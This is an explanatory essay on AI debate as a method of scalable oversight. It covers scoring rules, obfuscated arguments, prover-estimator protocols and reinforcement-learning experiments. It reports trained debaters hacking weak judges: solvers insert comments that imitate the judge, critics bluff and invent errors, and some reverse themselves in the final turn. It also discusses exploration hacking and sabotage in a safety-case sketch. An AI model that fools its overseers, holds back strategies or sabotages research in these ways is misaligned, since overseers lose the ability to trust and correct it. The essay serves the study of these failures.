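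All of these arguments keep the contest zero-sum. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, Abram Demski argues that this gives a losing debater a reason to keep lying, because conceding guarantees defeat and another dishonest reply might still win.

He proposes scoring each turn separately. The judge considers the new argument as if nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made the new argument gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0 for that turn. Points add up across turns, and the debate has some chance of ending after each one.

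In Demski's example, a user asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. The second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. It gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second then concedes.

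The scores are unequal to make conceding attractive. Suppose a beaten debater could make a dishonest reply that the opponent will certainly refute if the debate continues. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends first. The reply earns 1 point but loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so its average score is 1 − (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is 1, this equals *p*, and lying always scores better than conceding. If *L* is 2, it equals 2*p* − 1, which is negative, and so worse than conceding, when the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

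Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued against departing from zero-sum scoring. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge means a draw, but not if it means both debaters lose. Demski accepts that his own game has a related problem when the debaters aren't already honest. If convincing false replies are always available, a debater may resign at once to avoid repeatedly losing 2 points.

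Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments. Under Demski's scoring, the first debater can open with a lie. The second debater earns 1 point for an honest refutation but loses 2 if the liar responds with another convincing falsehood. If that is more than 50% likely, the second debater does better to concede and leave the lie unchallenged. In a zero-sum contest, it would at least have a reason to object.

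Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty if false arguments can always be convincingly refuted and honest ones eventually can't be. A losing debater may keep arguing, but that won't change the outcome. If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

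Demski conceded that his scoring has the benefit he claimed only under odd assumptions, at best, and that debate looks "pretty doomed overall" under those assumptions. He still preferred to assume that convincing lies exist but are harder to find than honest refutations, so training might find honesty first. This assumption is close to Irving and colleagues' original hypothesis, and changing the scoring does not remove the need for it.

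Shah had also argued that if bad arguments always have refutations, then every question with a correct answer can be divided into smaller ones until a person can verify each piece. Demski asked him to suppose that Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer, but neither debater could support it. Shah conceded that a debate would not produce that answer, and that Demski's assumptions did not imply the claim about dividing questions.

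## What if a false argument is too costly to refute?

When Alice miscounted the primes up to 100, Bob could tell at every stage which of her figures was too high. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that honest debaters often can't pinpoint the error in a false argument like this.

Researchers had people debate physics problems before judges who knew little physics. The judges were online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or use a vague phrase and later pick whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. Each round now took up one disputed claim from the round before, and the verdict depended on the last claim reached. A debater could also ask the opponent's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what a phrase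 had meant.

After these changes, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false without finding the error

Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the whole numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he could keep halving the range until he found the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either.

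Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in a debate. Bob could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so his failure to name one proves nothing. But they found no similar way to discredit the physics arguments. An expert may know the answer to a physics problem through concepts and intuitions built up over years, and these don't necessarily show which step of an unfamiliar argument is wrong.

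They also give a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. If *A* is true, the "if" claim is false. If *A* is false, the "if" claim counts as true in formal logic, and the claim that *A* is true is wrong. Either way, exactly one claim is wrong and nobody knows which. Alice can split each claim again using new statements, and still only one claim will be wrong. After seven rounds of splitting she has 128 steps, each more than 99% likely to be true, supporting a conclusion she knows is false.

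### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may challenge one step, which the judge then checks. He has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the wrong step. Otherwise, the judge sees that the step is correct and sides with Alice. If the judge can't check a step until Alice has split it into 100 smaller ones, Bob's chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

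Even a fairly reliable judge may not be able to detect a difference this small. If the judge gets 5% of checks wrong, an honest Alice with a flawless argument loses 5% of her debates. A lying Alice with one wrong step loses 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%. It would take thousands of debates to tell the two apart.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Barnes and Christiano started to write out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, and each argument had about 30 steps before it was half finished. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument must contain a mistake but that it's impossible to say where, just as an honest opponent does with an obfuscated argument. If the judge believes the objection, true conclusions that need long arguments always lose, but if the judge dismisses it, obfuscated arguments win.

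An honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would be easy to find. But the debater may be right about this and still be unable to prove it to a layperson, for instance if their only reason is a feel for which approaches to a problem tend to get messy. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search it for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

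### Writing out the whole argument

Irving and colleagues' result about PSPACE assumes debaters who can always find the flaw, so it doesn't apply here. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial effort to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, Bob now wins because he can check every step before choosing one to challenge. A liar who claims that a huge number has no factors would have to rule out every candidate in writing, which would take far too long.

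One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a plan to leave out studies with clear flaws. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so she estimates what share of them would say it is, perhaps three quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close to her estimate.

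The argument has to be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, the version that people could judge may be far too long to produce. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately.

When those judgments vary from person to person, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K*δ. The number of human judgments the protocol needs doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with *K*². A chain of 100 judgments that must all come out right has a *K* of about 100, so the protocol doesn't save any human judgments in that case.

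The fixed number can also be very large. With *K* = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate the share of raters on each side to within a fraction of a percentage point. If everyone would judge a step the same way, one rating is enough.

Alice can also make small errors in her estimates without losing the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she could use these errors to convey information unrelated to the question and still win.

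### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first posted in 2025, is meant for arguments too long to write out in full. Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. He only has to state reasonable uncertainty about it, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely it is to be right.
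2. Alice splits her claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts, which also fixes a probability for each part.
4. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. This part becomes the claim for the next round.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses in the same proportion if she names the wrong direction. Before the last round, an error means that Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit the one he gave for the whole. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. Alice may also receive a small reward at the start, and her chance of getting it is higher the more Bob agrees with her answer. The game is still zero-sum.

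Suppose Alice is lying and makes the 100-step argument. Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99%, and he specifies that exactly one step is false. If he treated the steps as independent, there would be a 37% chance that all of them are true, which contradicts the 0. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 when she picks the false step, so her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something Bob doesn't about where the flaw is.

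Now suppose that all 100 steps are true and Bob is lying. He can give the same estimates. Whenever Alice says that 99% is too low, she is right, but she gains only 0.01.

### Arguments that can lose a step

An honest debater gains more if the argument can survive some mistakes. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Suppose 66 of 99 studies are favourable. To deny the claim consistently, Bob must claim that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each of them about a 26% chance of being wrong. Alice can pick any one, say that his estimate of its chance of being right is too low, and gain 0.26.

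The protocol's stability assumption captures this difference. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability for each part is off by at most ε, the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε. The chain of 100 steps has a ρ of 100, and the drug studies have a ρ of about 4.

If Alice is honest, can answer every part correctly and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, where *d* is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If Alice lies, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can evaluate its parts. Bob needs more computing power than Alice for this, but the amount is limited. So if Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it, her best choice is to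 answer almost all questions correctly.

Bob's limit on computing power rises about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee against lying also holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no usable way to find it, because the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

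Honest debaters lose if they have only unstable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety, since a judge who rejects a true claim has at least not believed a lie. Barnes replied in the comments that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. A judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, she said, and she had wanted a way to recognise the honest ones. The protocol still excludes proofs and other arguments that need every step to be correct.

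Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but they don't know how often that is the case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### How much searching is unavoidable

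The judge's time is not the main obstacle, because the judge has to read very little once a debater points to the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much. If Alice writes out a computation of a million steps and Bob gives the position of an error, the judge reads about 20 binary digits to learn the position and three more to check the step. For 100 steps, ten digits in total are enough. But this assumes that Bob knows where the error is, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power.

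In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out how much searching the debaters must do. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact most don't. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper drawn at random from her two thirds has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of not supporting her claim. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore don't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

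If Alice splits claims three times in succession, each time into 99 papers with a two-thirds majority, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate out of 4³ = 64. An exhaustive search would have to check 99³, or about 970,000, parts. The protocol works for the same kinds of question as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not only on average.

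Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need substantially less searching if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that debaters can ask what people would say about a step but can't exploit any pattern in the answers. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of the 100-step chain. One debater has to search through a good share of the steps unless the debaters know something about how the steps are related.

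### What the proofs assume instead of honest debaters

These protocols' guarantees against lying hold whatever strategy a dishonest debater uses, so the judge doesn't have to trust either debater. The judge still has to trust that the debaters are suitably matched, that human judgments are accurate, and that the question has the right kind of argument.

Prover-estimator debate needs Bob, the estimator, to know what Alice, the prover, knows. Irving wrote in the comments on his post that two similar models could meet this condition if Bob can see Alice's reasoning or everything she has read. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't answer. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need this match, because an honest debater can beat a far stronger liar, but only if the whole argument is written out in full.

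*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If people share a bias, a debater wins by agreeing with it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who find any claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the parts, so she could word them to make the judges' answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for contradicting himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue that the protocol doesn't settle.

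A strong enough assumption about the question may make the opponent unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system and requires that the answer stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it change. If the answer can withstand errors in 5% of those judgments, a wrong answer means that more than 5% are false, and 60 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time. However, everyone has to agree on the exact computation at the start, whereas a debater can construct an argument during the debate.

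Chen, Kalai and Xi are especially concerned that debate needs one of the two systems to be truthful. The proofs partly answer this concern by showing that a truthful strategy wins, so a debater whose only goal is to win would have reason to adopt it. But the debater still has to learn that strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. In a sample debate, Alice's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. The models are very small by current standards, and the experiment did not get far enough to test obfuscated arguments.

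## Does training debaters to win make them more honest?

Chen and colleagues got debaters to cooperate by prompting them to, but training can undo the prompt's effect. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so if bluffing wins more verdicts than honesty, the model learns to bluff regardless of its original instructions.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) distinguish the choices that determine where training starts (the prompts and the model's initial weights) from those that determine where it leads (the order of turns and the judge's criteria). With enough training, the starting point may stop mattering. Most of the debaters in the experiments described so far had no training in debate, so their behaviour is evidence only about the starting point.

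The first training results were modest. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had a model debate copies of itself about the QuALITY stories and trained it to give the kinds of speeches that a judge model found convincing. The judge became about four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no similar gain. But the experimenters assigned the answers, and debaters had to defend the wrong one half of the time, so training could make them better advocates but couldn't teach them to choose the true answer.

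### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. They trained a single model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both solver and critic. The solver answers a competition mathematics problem, and the critic responds to the solution. The reward is divided between the two roles according to the judge's eight votes.

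The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never changed. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge assessed a model that was better at the task.

Such training risks reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward instead of getting better at the task. To test whether a critic reduces reward hacking, the researchers also trained solvers without a critic. For some, the judge read the solution and voted. For another, software compared the answer with the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling on how well a solver could do when trained on the judge's rewards.

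| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers express the benefit of debate as a share of the gap between the top and bottom rows:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 = 0.45

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy the solver lost by learning from a fallible judge, a gain of only about two percentage points. The 45% figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be 66% of the loss. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

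### How the judge held up

They consider the peak in accuracy less important than what came after it. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, where a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop the training there.

To measure how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

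MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.73. The solver then learns to make wrong answers convincing, and the judge accepts 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The judge is still right about 79 of the 100 answers, but its MCC has dropped to 0.34.

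In the actual experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The solvers without a critic had learned to insert comments written to look like remarks by the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn to insert fake comments, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

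Part of the delay may have occurred because the solver learned more slowly in general, including how to cheat. For stability, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning wouldn't easily explain why its late solutions lacked the tricks that the other solvers relied on.

Fooling the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Solvers trained on correct answers scored much higher on the training problems than on the test problems, but solvers trained on the judge's votes showed only a small difference. This is probably because a weakness in the judge is the same whatever the problem, so a solver that finds it on a few problems can use it on all of them.

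### Instructions to lie and instructions to be honest

The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong final answers. At first these solvers had very low accuracy, and some followed the instruction clumsily, writing in their solutions that they were supposed to get the answer wrong. Training brought them to about the same peak accuracy as solvers with ordinary instructions. By then they ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

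This is encouraging, but debate explains only part of the result. Solvers without a critic also stopped following the instruction, because correct answers won more votes in both set-ups. Kenton and colleagues also describe the test as mild. A model can easily discard an instruction in a prompt, but it might keep a dishonest aim acquired through earlier training.

Instructions didn't keep the critics honest either. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critics often conceded early in training, but late in training they rarely did and behaved like critics whose prompt told them to attack. The scoring explains this change, because a critic gets nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the solver, but gets 0.125 if it complains about the wording of the problem and one vote changes.

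With the normal judge, this adversarial behaviour was fairly harmless. Some critics pointed out steps the solver had skipped, and others quibbled over ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes.

The critics behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They now relied mostly on bluffs, attributing statements to the solver that it hadn't made or falsely accusing it of misreading the problem. The judge had the solution and could have checked these claims, but it was easily swayed. Critics told to mislead the judge also invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this because the invented errors persuaded the judge.

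Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge pay attention to the mathematics again, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals were not good examples of honest argument, because the solver responded to the critic's bluffs with accusations and emphatic formatting.

All of these results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, their length impressed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. But a critic who has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it.

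A further experiment used the correct answers to reward critics for telling the truth. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, while those rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise a wrong answer, but had trouble convincing the judge that it was wrong.

### Better answers from a dishonest critic

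Wells and colleagues got a more lopsided result from a similar game. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than that of a solver trained without a critic, but lower than that of one trained on correct answers.

Meanwhile, in the version with a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and reverse itself in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen was the judge.

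The solver could improve while the judge was rejecting good work because training doesn't need accurate verdicts, only ones that favour correct answers over wrong ones. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and compared each solver's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce this to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but it is still four times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so the solver learns to prefer correct answers.

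Wells and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer might accept a lying critic in order to get accurate answers from the solver, if users will only ever see the solver's answers. This is harder to accept when the same model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because the model that answers the user's questions has also practised bluffing. Neither study tested whether the bluffing carries over to answers given outside a debate.

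Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and suggest this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write. With the harder problems, the stronger judge and the word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw debate reduce reward hacking.

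Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest heavily penalizing the critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would produce a sound protocol or only lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

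### Does the critic need to be trained?

Debate is supposed to improve on an ordinary second opinion because competition makes both sides argue better. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to measure how much competition adds in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Because training is expensive, they imitated it by generating many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge.

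For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates. The method, called best-of-*n*, amounts to drawing *n* responses at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If a response ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of selecting it is

(*r* ÷ *N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

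With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the top response has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random pick. A larger *n* represents more training. The researchers can apply this method to the critic, choosing the critiques that hurt the solution most, and then choose the solutions that best withstand those critiques.

The tests covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Without a critic, stronger selection made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Selecting the best critiques made no measurable difference overall. An ordinary critic prompted not to concede did about as well as one optimised to win.

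This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. They conclude that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Both findings could be right. Best-of-*n* chooses among solutions the model would already write, one question at a time. In a long training run, the solver could discover a trick that beats a fixed critic on every question, and Gould and colleagues note that their method can't detect such tricks.

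On five of the ten programming questions, selecting harder for winning critiques helped because the best critiques worked out a specific case in which the program fails. On another question, no critique managed this, and selecting harder made the outcome worse.

One of their examples shows that a winning critique needn't be accurate. The program is supposed to calculate how many random steps a walker takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. In a simple case, the walker starts in the middle of a row of three points. The critic says that the answer is 4 and the program gives 6, and the judge rejects the program outright. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The program is wrong, but so is the evidence that convinced the judge. Another critique of the same program agrees with its answer of 6, and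 the judge leans slightly towards accepting the program.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 follow-up to Irving and colleagues' image experiment, also suggests that the opponent plays a limited role. With a fixed judge, verdicts became less accurate as a lone consultant became more capable, while accuracy in debate stayed about the same. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's guesses from many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mainly to prevent reward hacking, rather than help the judge with questions it couldn't otherwise answer. When the judge was trained too, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

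### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would look like for a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a system counts as honest if its answers are right, whatever its intentions. The argument has four parts:

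1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can, so that they have reached an approximate equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small after the company starts using the system.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Training can settle down without establishing the first part. A model that wanted to preserve some dishonest habit could avoid trying certain strategies, such as good counterarguments that it didn't want people to know about, and training can't reinforce what the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They don't yet know how to rule it out, but one of their ideas is to freeze the solver and keep training its opponent. If the solver's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking.

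The second part needs a standard of correctness that doesn't rely on knowing the answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge examine each branch. They assume that this procedure would mostly reach the truth. A debate has to reach the same verdicts while following only one branch. Obfuscated arguments would make the verdicts differ, because the full procedure would find the flaw and the debaters wouldn't. They therefore rely on prover-estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable.

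For the third part, the company would keep training the system while using it, and would subject every answer and action to debate. For the fourth, the agent would work in a closed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and send out a research paper, and the company would then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system chose every error to do as much damage as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more errors than the system can make.

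Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, gets 1% of them wrong, and would need 50 bad actions to sabotage a paper. It makes about ten errors per session, far fewer than 50. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 sessions and does everything wrong in the hundredth would also average 1%. The calculation is reassuring only if the agent can't concentrate its errors in one session, which is why the case depends on retraining the agent frequently and preventing it from coordinating across sessions.

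The training experiments bear on a few of these assumptions:

| What the safety case needs | Evidence from training debaters |
|---|---|
| Training settles into an equilibrium | Kenton and colleagues saw no consistent improvement in either role after about 40% of the training |
| The debaters hold no strategies back | No direct test; the solvers that dropped their instruction to lie weren't trying to resist training |
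| Obfuscated arguments don't win | No test; Guan and Hou's small models didn't get far enough |
| Arguments are stable | No test |
| Judges have no large systematic errors | Critics found and exploited such errors in both mathematics experiments |
| Errors stay rare and harmless in use | No test |

Kenton and colleagues got the result in the first row by matching solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. It suggests that training had settled, but not that it had found the best strategies. Their experiments also used a simpler game than prover-estimator debate, so its failures may not carry over. Still, Buhl and colleagues require a game in which no dishonest answer earns more than an honest one, and the critics' side of this simpler game clearly doesn't meet that requirement. Buhl and colleagues also say that the overall argument "is not strong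 with current techniques."

### Mistakes that a judge makes every time

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes matter little, because they favour each side equally often and cancel out over many debates. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if judges consistently prefer long answers, debaters learn to give them.

The difference matters for their final safeguard, in which the company debates a finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, it can pass all three.

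Debaters can also seek out claims that the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analysed this problem in recursive debate, where debaters keep splitting a claim and the judge sees only the last piece. The judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. A judge who is wrong about one claim in a hundred will rarely err on claims chosen at random, but a liar who can steer the debate towards that one claim may win every time. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that what counts is the judge's performance on the worst claims a debater can reach, not its average performance.

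People do have such weaknesses. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 (62%) of the 196 verdicts they explained in writing. Judges who based their decision on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though there were few such cases.

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of diverse judges as a remedy. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With seven judges, that rises to 87%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many judges there are.

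Carro and colleagues tested juries in their debates about science and technology. The accuracy of human juries, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). None of the AI juries improved significantly, and adding more judges didn't help. When most members were copies of one model with the same false belief, the jury's verdict was wrong too. Discussion made these uniform juries worse. In those with three members, a lone member with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone member with the wrong answer. In diverse juries the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%.

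These debaters had fixed answers and no training, so they weren't searching for the jury's weak points. A trained debater would search for them, and even a diverse jury may share some biases. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. The rules would then need a way to stop a liar from blocking a claim that would expose the lie.

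## Is it enough that every statement in a debate is true?

Perfect evidence checks would have stopped the bluffs that trained critics learned. Kovařík and Carey study how debate can still go wrong when debaters can only make true statements in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

### Debates in which nobody can lie

Their model treats the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features, and for a yes-or-no question it is 1 or 0. Both debaters know the value of every feature. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for how the world might be, updates them correctly on the 2*N* features revealed, and estimates the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate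 gains what the other loses.

Kovařík and Carey don't consider lying because it wouldn't help a debater win. As in the game with the hidden photograph, the judge can check one feature, so an opponent can expose any false report. The debaters therefore make only true statements, but they choose which ones to make.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does, so a wrong answer can't win.

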